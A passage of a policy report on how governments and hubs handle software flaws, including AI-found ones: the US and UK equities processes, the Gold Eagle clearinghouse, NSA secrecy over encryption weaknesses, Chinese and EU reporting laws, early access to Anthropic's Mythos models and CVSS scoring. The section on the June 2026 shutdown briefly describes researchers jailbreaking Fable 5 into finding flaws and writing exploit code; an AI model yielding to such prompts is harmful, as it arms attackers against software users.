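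Four of the board's ten member departments and agencies conduct or oversee spying, military hacking or police hacking: the Defense Department (including the NSA), the CIA, the Justice Department (including the FBI) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The other six are Homeland Security, Treasury, State, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The first four lack a majority, but they find most of the flaws, write the first recommendation and know best how useful a flaw is to them.

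The charter groups the criteria under four headings. The defensive criteria cover how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and whether users would install a patch. The operational criteria cover what the flaw is worth for intelligence, military or police work, and whether agencies have another way to get the same result. The other two headings cover the effects on the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter does not assign weights to any of the criteria.

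The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can publish advice that protects users without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret or let the maker find out indirectly.

The exceptions are the weakest part of the review process. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can prevent disclosure, and so can sensitive operations. Agencies keep their own lists of such flaws and report them to the board's chair. Other members learn only how many there are, and the detailed rules are in a classified annex. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a mass shooter in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details. Other agencies can avoid review by buying tools in the same way.

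### What the numbers show

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that the makers had fixed before the NSA told them, so the agency withheld fewer than 9% for national security reasons. But the figure doesn't show how long the agency kept flaws before disclosing them, so a flaw it used for five years and then disclosed would count toward the 91%.

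Suppose agencies review 100 flaws a year, disclose 91 immediately and keep 9 for five years each. They would report a disclosure rate of 91% while holding 9 × 5 = 45 flaws on any given day. The 9 kept each year could also be the most dangerous of the 100, since dangerous flaws tend to be the most useful to the agencies.

A 2019 law requires an annual count. The first public figure covered fiscal year 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new that year, and the board had reviewed the other 10 in earlier years. It had presumably decided to keep those 10 at first. If so, about a quarter of the year's disclosures came at least one review late. The government did not publish how many flaws it kept, so outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate to compare with the NSA's 91%.

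### The British version

Britain has the same conflict inside one organization. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps the public and companies defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, the eavesdropping agency. GCHQ published its equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and if it wants to keep one secret, the case goes to an Equity Board. Difficult cases go on to a committee under the NCSC's chief executive, so the head of the defensive branch has the most say in a dispute. In the US, such disputes go to the National Security Council, which answers to the president.

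The British agencies also start from a presumption of disclosure and reconsider the flaws they keep at least once a year. A judicial commissioner who supervises the intelligence services can inspect the process, which the American charter doesn't provide for. The exceptions are broad here too, covering flaws shared by allies that have already reviewed them and flaws in software its maker no longer supports. GCHQ does not publish an annual count.

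### Can a report to Gold Eagle reach the NSA's hackers?

If a bank's AI tool found a flaw in a popular router and the bank reported it to Gold Eagle, no public rule would stop the NSA from using the flaw. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote after the clearinghouse's July launch that key questions about it remained open. The government has not since described any barrier between the clearinghouse and the NSA's offensive side.

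Trump's order in the Federal Register only tells Treasury to consult the NSA's director, but another law firm, Steptoe, reads it as making the director part of the clearinghouse. A member might see the reports, while an official whom Treasury consults might only advise on the design. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, also helps manage Gold Eagle.

Section 3 of the order provides for rules on confidentiality, insider risk and use when AI companies give the government early access to their models. The paragraph on the clearinghouse contains nothing similar. CISA has shown that agencies can promise to limit how they use reports of flaws. Its 2020 template for agencies that accept reports about their own systems commits them to using the reports only for defensive purposes.

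The equities charter wouldn't fill the gap either. If the bank has also told the router's maker, the flaw counts as publicly known under the charter, even though the public doesn't know about it. The flaw then falls outside the process, and the NSA can use it without asking the board until customers install the patch. If only Gold Eagle knows, the charter applies in principle, since it covers flaws that the government learns of from any source. But it exempts reports from outside researchers that the government means to disclose quickly. The board therefore doesn't vote on retaining those flaws, and it doesn't decide who may use them in the meantime.

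The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers more protection. It encourages companies to share information about threats, including security vulnerabilities. Agencies may use this information only to protect systems and for a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting certain crimes, so they may not use it to break into a foreign ministry's computers. However, a lawyer could argue that breaking into a foreign hacking group's computers protects American systems, and a company would be unlikely to find out if the NSA used its report this way. The protection also depends on Congress renewing the act, which lapsed for six weeks in late 2025.

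The bank has two practical defenses. It can tell the maker about the flaw before or when it tells Gold Eagle, so that work on a patch starts whatever the agencies decide. CERT/CC's rules also let the finder publish the flaw at any time, although it is unclear whether they apply to reports sent through Gold Eagle.

Keeping flaws from the hub might also leave the government as a whole worse off. Suppose the NSA kept 10 of the best flaws out of 10,000. If companies suspected this and sent even 1% fewer reports, the hub would lose 100 flaws that makers could have fixed. These numbers are made up, but the effect is plausible, because GovCIO Media & Research reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. Foreign companies would have the most reason to stay away. Withholding flaws in this way would be a case of capture, in which one agency steers a hub toward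 its own interests and away from those the hub should protect.

Some people who know the equities process well think AI has made it obsolete. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Daniel, who ran the process under Obama, argue that the coming flood of flaws means the process must change (Daniel, 2026, *After the Flood*). The only public measure of the board's output is 39 disclosures in a year, whereas Anthropic alone reported 3,491 flaws to open-source projects between May and November 2026. A monthly meeting can't examine thousands of flaws one at a time. The annual review is also too slow, because a freely available model can match a restricted one after four months, and a flaw that was hard to find at one review may be easy to find long before the next.

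### The weaknesses in encryption, December 2026

In 2026, AI companies gave the NSA advance knowledge of flaws that no software maker can patch. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began talks that summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. In these talks, which stayed secret for months, the companies said they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption.

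On 2 December, the public learned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The NSA disclosed this in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director. It also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected algorithms.

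Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies coordinated their statements that day to calm fears.

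Britain learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that it was new, valid and no immediate threat, and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also backed the NSA's assessment.

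#### What the secrecy cost

The warning was vague enough to mislead people. On 30 November Anthropic had published a paper on a possible weakness in the mathematics behind the new post-quantum algorithms, and Otto's article linked the NSA's warning to it. Whitehouse explained the next day that the two were unrelated. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), describes how experts tried to work out what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the encryption code of the Go programming language, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses to agree on secret keys. Bruce Schneier had heard something similar from a source. Bitcoin, which also relies on such curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

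There is a good case for withholding the methods, because nobody can replace the world's encryption in 90 days and a published attack would help attackers for years. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. A name would tell rivals where to search, but Valsorda's reading of the guidance may already have done that. Naming the algorithms would change the advice little, since organizations have to replace all the older public-key algorithms anyway. The main benefit would be helping companies that can't replace everything at once decide which systems to replace first.

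The warning resembles one of the charter's middle options, which is to give users advice that protects them without describing the flaw. The charter requires any agency that learns of a flaw in NSA-approved encryption to report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the board. It is not publicly known whether the board considered these weaknesses.

#### Whether the NSA already knew

Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first, since the companies say the weaknesses have always existed and the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which suggests that the NSA hadn't found them. But he might have meant new to the public, and as a British official he would be unlikely to reveal such an American secret. The NSA's behavior is some evidence that it had not long been using the weaknesses in secret, because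 it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected, and it loses access to targets that follow its advice.

The NSA could still benefit from the discovery. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the agency's reasons for haste is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. The NSA presumably collects theirs too. A method of breaking the old algorithms keeps some of its intelligence value for years, because it can decrypt collected messages even after the senders have switched to new algorithms.

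#### A first look for the NSA

The NSA also asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pause their AI research on cryptography, and they did, according to two unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three had paused. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, limit what customers can do with commercial models and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first.

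OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such results and when. The argument for giving the government a first look is that foreign spies could steal a discovery from a company, and that the NSA has the staff to judge how serious it is. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's objection that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". He also thinks that no government can keep a monopoly on mathematics. Some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones, so pausing the research may not keep the results from other countries for long. But a pause would stop American companies from finding the next weakness early enough to warn anyone.

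Soghoian proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST's only statement, on 3 December, named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. Under his proposal, the government wouldn't have to publish an attack, and cryptographers could check its advice without trusting an agency that also breaks codes. But more people would know the secret, and any of them could leak it.

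Giving the NSA a first look at findings would go further than Gold Eagle, which companies join voluntarily. The NSA would see the flaws before any other outsider, and it has reason to keep them for its own use. It also already runs the secretariat of the board that reviews decisions to keep flaws. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends the rules as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

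## Laws that make companies report unfixed flaws

A company that distrusts Gold Eagle can decline to report to it, but laws in China and the European Union require companies to report some flaws. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to tell a ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell in the EU have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

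Laws that require vendors to report flaws also cover flaws that finders meant to disclose only to the vendor. If the Chinese rule had applied when OpenAI reported the V8 flaw to Google, Google would have had to tell the ministry within two days, regardless of what OpenAI wanted. The EU rule would not have required Google to report the flaw, because nobody was known to be exploiting it.

A legal duty to report flaws also removes a check on misuse. Companies that suspect an agency of exploiting their reports can send fewer to a voluntary hub, which gives the hub's managers a reason not to misuse them. If the law requires reporting, companies can only look less hard for flaws, and people who find flaws can stop telling the companies about them.

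### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. The rules require companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and software companies. *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains that this duty also covers foreign companies doing business in China (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023).

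The regulations also bar people who find flaws from publishing them before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's maker and MIIT. Finders may not publish proof-of-concept code or exaggerate a flaw's severity. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish details, according to Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024).

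Some of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, but without the deadline. A finder in China who needs the maker and the ministry to cooperate can't hurry a slow maker by threatening to publish.

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the rules "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure" of such information and explicitly support telling makers directly, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). This fairly describes part of the text but does not cover what the government does with its own copy of the information.

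#### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known punishment under the new system concerned Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. In late November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found a severe flaw in it and, as disclosure guidelines recommend, privately told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. A month later MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry directly and promptly, according to an earlier Atlantic Council report.

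Because Log4j was not Alibaba's product, Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code. If so, a Chinese company that uses an AI model to search foreign open-source projects must report any flaws the model finds to the ministry. The penalty was mild but public, and it fell on one of the country's largest companies for doing what most security researchers would have praised.

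### From the ministry to the intelligence service

MIIT's database has five parts, covering general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made products for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. MIIT passes the reports to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, but does not publish them.

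CNCERT/CC has its own database and gives a group of partner organizations access to the reports in it. The partners are supposed to build the data into services that protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found three troubling names on the list:

- The Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.
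- A center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches "attack and defense".

Published rules and membership lists are good evidence that these organizations can obtain reports, but they don't show what the organizations do with the reports. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack, and they could see little of MIIT's system, which only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can enter.

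The intelligence ministry also gets flaws without going through MIIT. It runs a second national database, CNNVD, and 151 companies had agreements to supply it in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The minimums for all tiers add up to 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, or about 38 flaws a week. The 2021 rule also gives the state the flaws that companies find in their own products or that outsiders report to them, which it had no regular way to collect before.

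Hacking contests are another source of flaws. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from entering foreign contests, where they had been revealing flaws to the makers for prize money, and a domestic contest called the Tianfu Cup replaced them. Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that its employees believed exploits from the contest reached contractors through provincial security offices, according to Lawfare. The employees could have been wrong, but they were in a position to know.

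#### Late entries in the national database

Evidence that the intelligence ministry uses such reports in attacks predates the 2021 rule. Moriuchi and Ladd, who worked for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, had already found that CNNVD usually listed flaws faster than the American NVD. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (2017), they examined the exceptions, which tended to be dangerous flaws, and concluded that the ministry had probably held them back while its hackers considered or used them.

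A statistical pattern can't prove this, since dangerous flaws might simply take longer to check, but later events make that explanation harder to believe. In March 2018, Recorded Future accused the database's managers of altering public data to hide the ministry's influence. Cary and Del Rosso later found that the ministry had wiped the site's historical data.

Cary and Del Rosso make a similar but weaker argument about the 2021 rule. They suspect that MIIT often doesn't tell makers about the flaws it collects. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One explanation is that it now has to wait for a patch before publishing. But if MIIT were telling makers about the flaws, they would have issued patches and the entries would have appeared late. A foreign company that was reporting its own flaws to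 MIIT told Cary and Del Rosso that MIIT sent it none in return, and that it was also receiving far fewer reports from China. This evidence comes from one unnamed company and one type of product, and researchers may also have stopped using a voluntary database once they had to report elsewhere.

#### Microsoft's inference

Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* described a rise in zero-days used by Chinese state hackers and called it a "likely" result of the 2021 rule. The mechanism is plausible, and the timing fits. But the rule had been in force for less than a year, and Cary and Del Rosso concede that this gives too little data to establish a trend.

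Counts of zero-days are also small, so they vary a lot by chance. If Chinese groups used, say, eight a year on average, they would use twelve or more in about one year out of nine by chance alone. Even a real rise could have other causes, such as the supply from CNNVD's companies and the domestic contests, or better detection by companies like Microsoft. A more convincing test would compare products whose makers report to MIIT with products whose makers don't. If the rule were supplying the hackers with flaws, their zero-days should have shifted toward products whose makers report. Microsoft's figures, as Cary and Del Rosso describe them, don't include that comparison.

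### The European rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in Europe. Article 14, which took effect before most of the law, requires manufacturers to report a flaw only once reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it against someone's system. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers their updates.

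For an exploited flaw, the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires three reports:

| Report | Deadline | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation | That attackers are using a flaw, and the countries where the product is on sale |
| Notification | 72 hours after the same moment | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the manufacturer has done, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
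| Final report | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available | Severity and impact, details of the remedy, and anything known about the attackers |

The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification instead.

A manufacturer reporting under Article 14 can describe a flaw in general terms until a remedy exists. The full description comes afterward, when it is less useful to anyone who steals it. CERT/CC, by contrast, asks for a proof of concept at the start, on its reporting form.

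#### Who receives the reports

The manufacturer files once, on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA and one national CSIRT can read the report immediately. That CSIRT forwards it to the CSIRTs of every other member state where the product is on sale, and gives the regulators who enforce the law the information they need. For a product sold in all 27 countries, at least 28 bodies receive the report. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the patch was out, the chance of a leak would be about 25%.

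The first CSIRT to receive a report is normally the one in the EU country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions or, if that is unclear, where it has the most employees. For several large American companies this is probably Ireland, where they have their European headquarters. One small country's team may therefore hold the first copy of many of the most important reports.

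That team may delay sending a report on, though it never has to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out three kinds of grounds:

- The information is too sensitive to share yet, for example because a patch is due shortly, because finder and maker are still in coordinated disclosure, or because even unskilled attackers could build an exploit from the report.
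- A particular CSIRT can't keep the report safe, perhaps because it has been hacked, is badly short of staff or relies on outdated software. The delay then applies to that team only.
- Attackers have compromised the platform itself.

The second kind requires one government's team to judge another's security, which is awkward, and teams may be reluctant to do it.

Separate, narrower exceptions limit what ENISA receives. It gets only an outline of the report if the manufacturer indicates that attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, that sharing the report would harm that state's essential interests, or that wider sharing would create an imminent high risk. The first CSIRT still receives the report in all of these cases.

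#### The platform since September

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. Six days earlier, it still had no published web address, according to ComplexDiscovery. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that companies' systems could not file automatically in the first version, so employees type each report into a web form, in English. A person can file up to 20 reports in a manufacturer's name before the CSIRT has confirmed their link to it.

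In guidance updated on 15 October, ENISA tells companies to wait if the platform is down, though they may contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime. ENISA also acknowledges that the 72-hour counter runs for 48 hours from the early warning, so a company that sends its warning after two hours would see its next report marked overdue at hour 50. ENISA released version 1.3 on 4 November, but voluntary reports of unexploited flaws, which the law also provides for, were to come later.

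No count of reports appears to be public as of early December. The law requires a report on trends only every two years, so the first is due by September 2028. The duty is also hard to enforce so far, because the article on penalties appears to apply only from 11 December 2027. From that date, the duty will also cover open-source foundations.

ENISA must tell the CSIRTs and the Commission about any security incident that affects the platform. The article does not mention telling the manufacturers whose reports the platform holds, although they would most need to know.

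### The 2023 open letter

The Commission's original proposal also had a 24-hour deadline. On 3 October 2023, 56 experts from organizations including Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab opposed it in an open letter to the officials negotiating the law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces the letter.

The signatories saw three dangers. Governments could use the reports for spying, since the draft did not forbid it and almost no member state had transparent oversight of such use. Dozens of agencies would hold a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws, which would attract thieves, and just knowing that a flaw existed could help a skilled person reconstruct it. Finally, companies might be less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to many notices to governments.

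They wanted the reporting duty removed or changed in four ways, and got one of the four clearly:

- *A ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack.* The articles on reporting contain no such ban. They require confidentiality, and sharing on a need-to-know basis while a flaw has no remedy.
- *Reports only after a remedy exists, within 72 hours of its release.* Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, but left most of the detail to the final report.
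- *An exemption for flaws that researchers exploit in good faith.* The final law grants this.
- *An international standard for disclosure as the baseline.* The reporting articles refer instead to the coordinated disclosure procedure in another EU law.

Lawmakers also changed who gets the reports first. Under the proposal, manufacturers would have notified ENISA, according to Computer Weekly. The final law requires them to notify ENISA and a national CSIRT at the same time. Member states had asked for this change in July 2023, before the experts' letter, so it did not originate with the letter.

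#### "Attackers already know"

Defenders of Article 14 can say that it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so attackers would learn nothing new from the reports. They can also say that this limit keeps the number of unfixed flaws in a hub small. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, or about 19 a week. If each took 10 weeks to fix, a hub that received every one would hold about 190 unfixed flaws at a time. A hub that received all of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in those months would hold about 13,600 at the same rate of fixing. The figure of 190 is an overestimate, because many flaws already have a patch when attackers first use them.

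The law also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the exploited flaw and how to protect themselves, after which many outsiders know about it anyway. Reporting only after the patch, as the signatories wanted, would have kept national teams from warning hospitals or power companies during an attack, when a warning helps most.

But a single attacker using a flaw is enough to trigger a report, and other attackers may not know about the flaw. If a spy service has been quietly using one against three embassies, a report reveals it to 28 bodies whose employees had never heard of it. Somebody has also already found each of the 190 flaws worth using, so a thief would get a small collection in which nearly every flaw was useful. Final reports may describe the attackers, so a spy service that read them could learn which of its operations defenders had discovered.

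The signatories' point about reconstruction has grown stronger since 2023. In October 2026 Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night, working from a hint. An early warning that attackers are using a flaw in a named product is at least as good a hint. The defence of Article 14 is therefore convincing for flaws that attackers use widely, but much less convincing for flaws that a single group uses against a few targets.

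### How the two laws differ

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | All flaws in their products, and apparently flaws they find in other people's | Flaws that attackers have used, and severe incidents |
| How soon | 48 hours after discovery | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation, with more detail later |
| Who may read it | MIIT, the police ministry, CNCERT/CC and its partners, including an office of the intelligence ministry | One national CSIRT and ENISA, then CSIRTs in other countries where the product is on sale, and regulators as needed |
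| Limits on offensive use | None known | Confidentiality and need-to-know sharing, but no ban |

What triggers a report matters more as AI finds more flaws. A company in China that uses an AI tool to find 1,000 flaws in its own product must report all of them to the government, but if it sells the product in Europe, it must report a flaw there only once someone exploits it. The number of published flaws has been rising much faster than the number exploited, so reports would probably grow several times as fast under a rule like China's as under the EU's.

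Chinese and European rules differ less than they should on whether intelligence agencies can use the reports. Chinese rules send reports toward an intelligence service. European rules do not, but their reporting articles don't explicitly ban governments from using reports for intelligence work. Some European response teams also work closely with intelligence agencies. Spain's CCN-CERT is part of the national intelligence agency, although a civilian Spanish team may receive these reports instead. Neither the EU nor most of its members have published anything like the American or British equities process.

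A ban would have been the easiest of the four changes to grant, because it would not have delayed any warnings. It would be hard to enforce, since an agency could say it had found the flaw independently. But it would restrain officials who follow the law, and give companies grounds to complain if evidence of misuse emerged.

In the US, reporting flaws to the government remains voluntary, and Cary and Del Rosso advise against copying China. They argue that the reports would do little to help the American government defend private networks, since makers patched flaws in nine days on average in 2018 and 2019, by one security company's count. They would rather see public CVE numbers assigned faster, so that every defender learns of a flaw at once.

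Their argument about speed also applies to attackers. If patches took nine days, China's rule would give its intelligence service a head start of only about a week, plus the time users took to install the patch. If patches took as long as the Zero Day Initiative's median wait of 96 to 119 days, the head start would be at least 94 days.

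## Who is warned first and what is fixed first

A Chinese law gives the country's intelligence service a head start in learning about software flaws. A hub's ordinary rules can give banks, paying members or government departments a similar head start, without any leak. The hub's staff choose whom to warn early and which flaws to send for fixing first, so everyone who is warned later, or whose software is fixed later, stays exposed for longer.

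### Paid warnings from CERT/CC

In April 2001 CERT/CC and the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade group, launched the Internet Security Alliance. InternetNews' *Groups* reported that companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on their revenue, to hear of threats 45 days before anyone else. The Nasdaq stock exchange, the insurer AIG and the bank Mellon Financial joined early. The money was a membership fee paid to the alliance, not a direct payment to CERT/CC for the warnings, and members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions*.

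Two years later CERT/CC lost one of its best sources because of the arrangement. Next Generation Security Software, a British company, had discovered the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm used in January 2003. The company learned of the early warnings when a vendor told it that government departments had been in touch about its latest findings before any patch existed. Its co-founder Mark Litchfield objected that CERT/CC was taking money for research the company had provided for free. Fisher (2003), in *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*, reports that Litchfield offered to continue under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, that CERT/CC declined, and that the company decided to report only to vendors from then on.

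Jeffrey Carpenter, who managed CERT/CC, replied that the policy had been on its website for more than two years. He also said the government didn't want to pay the whole bill when industry benefited too. InternetNews' *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus* reports that, under the policy, early warnings went to "anyone who can contribute to the solution" and whom CERT/CC trusted. The recipients included the center's sponsors and the alliance's members.

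Warning a vendor early helps all of its customers, because the vendor can write the patch that protects them. A bank warned early about a flaw in someone else's database program can protect its depositors by filtering traffic to its own servers, but this doesn't make the patch arrive sooner, and the bank becomes one more place from which details of the flaw can leak. The case for early warning is therefore strong for organizations that write fixes and much weaker for those that only install them.

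### Choosing partners for Mythos

Since April 2026, early access has also included access to the AI model that finds the flaws. A company that scans its own code with Claude Mythos Preview learns of the flaws before any hub does. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so. Each new one had to meet Anthropic's security standards, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

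One argument for such a small circle is secrecy. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a warning or the model itself, going from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak from about 40% to 87%. The other argument is that a fix by Apple or Cisco protects far more people than a fix by a small company. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access is the best evidence that the program helped its members' customers.

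Critics mostly object to who was left out. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* points out that the twelve launch partners were all American and included no allied country's computer emergency response team. They also included none of the US agencies that look after particular sectors, which are the main federal channel to operators with little money. Market analysts at ABI Research argue that restricted access gives more market power to companies that already have a lot of it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, could use what they learn from the model to improve security products that compete with those of excluded firms.

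Anthropic concedes much of this. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools, and 200 is at most 0.2% of that. It also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, but GLM 5.3 came out after four months. A head start that short is useful mainly to partners whose patches reach everybody else quickly. The Linux Foundation, a launch partner, wanted open-source maintainers to get the tools free, so that access would not depend on "the cash and the headcount" (Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*). The benefits of early access probably spread furthest through maintainers, because so many products contain their code.

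Finance has benefited from the new hubs too. Lightwell's premium service was open only to financial companies at first, and Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also oversees national banks. There is some reason to start there, because a payment system that fails can hurt people who have never heard of it. But large banks already spend heavily on security, while a hospital running the same component has to wait or find help elsewhere. No public rule requires Gold Eagle to warn banks earlier or prevents it from doing so.

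### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly stopped Anthropic from choosing its own partners. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which a US official confirmed to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

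The letter used export controls, the rules that require a license to send sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that only ten days earlier the president had ordered a system of voluntary cooperation on new models.

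The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both sides may be right, since a company can be slow to answer a warning about a minor problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics.

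On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on a government list, and kept the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organizations at more than 100, all of them American companies and agencies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both Anthropic models, ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

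Need had little bearing on who could keep looking for flaws during those weeks. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos still had the older Mythos Preview, which the order apparently did not cover. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA lost its access. ENISA was then less than three months from opening the platform that receives Europe's reports of exploited flaws.

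When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It might well have joined the clearinghouse anyway, because it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the president's order. The episode is good evidence that the government has leverage over the companies that find the most flaws, but weaker evidence that it used this leverage to get reports. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points to Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which an official could upset by switching its models off again. A company in that position will find it hard to refuse a request for an early look at its findings, even if complying is formally voluntary.

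### Four ways to rank a flaw

Every hub collects more flaws than the available people can fix. In August 2026 Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization", and the agency has urged organizations to automate as much of that work as they can (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Four public systems offer ways to prioritize flaws.

#### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which many organizations still use, an analyst answers eight questions and turns each answer into a number. Four questions concern the difficulty of the attack: whether the attacker can reach the program over a network, needs special conditions, needs an account, or needs a user to do something such as open a file. Three concern the damage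 to secrecy, to the accuracy of data and to availability. The remaining question is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. If it doesn't, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

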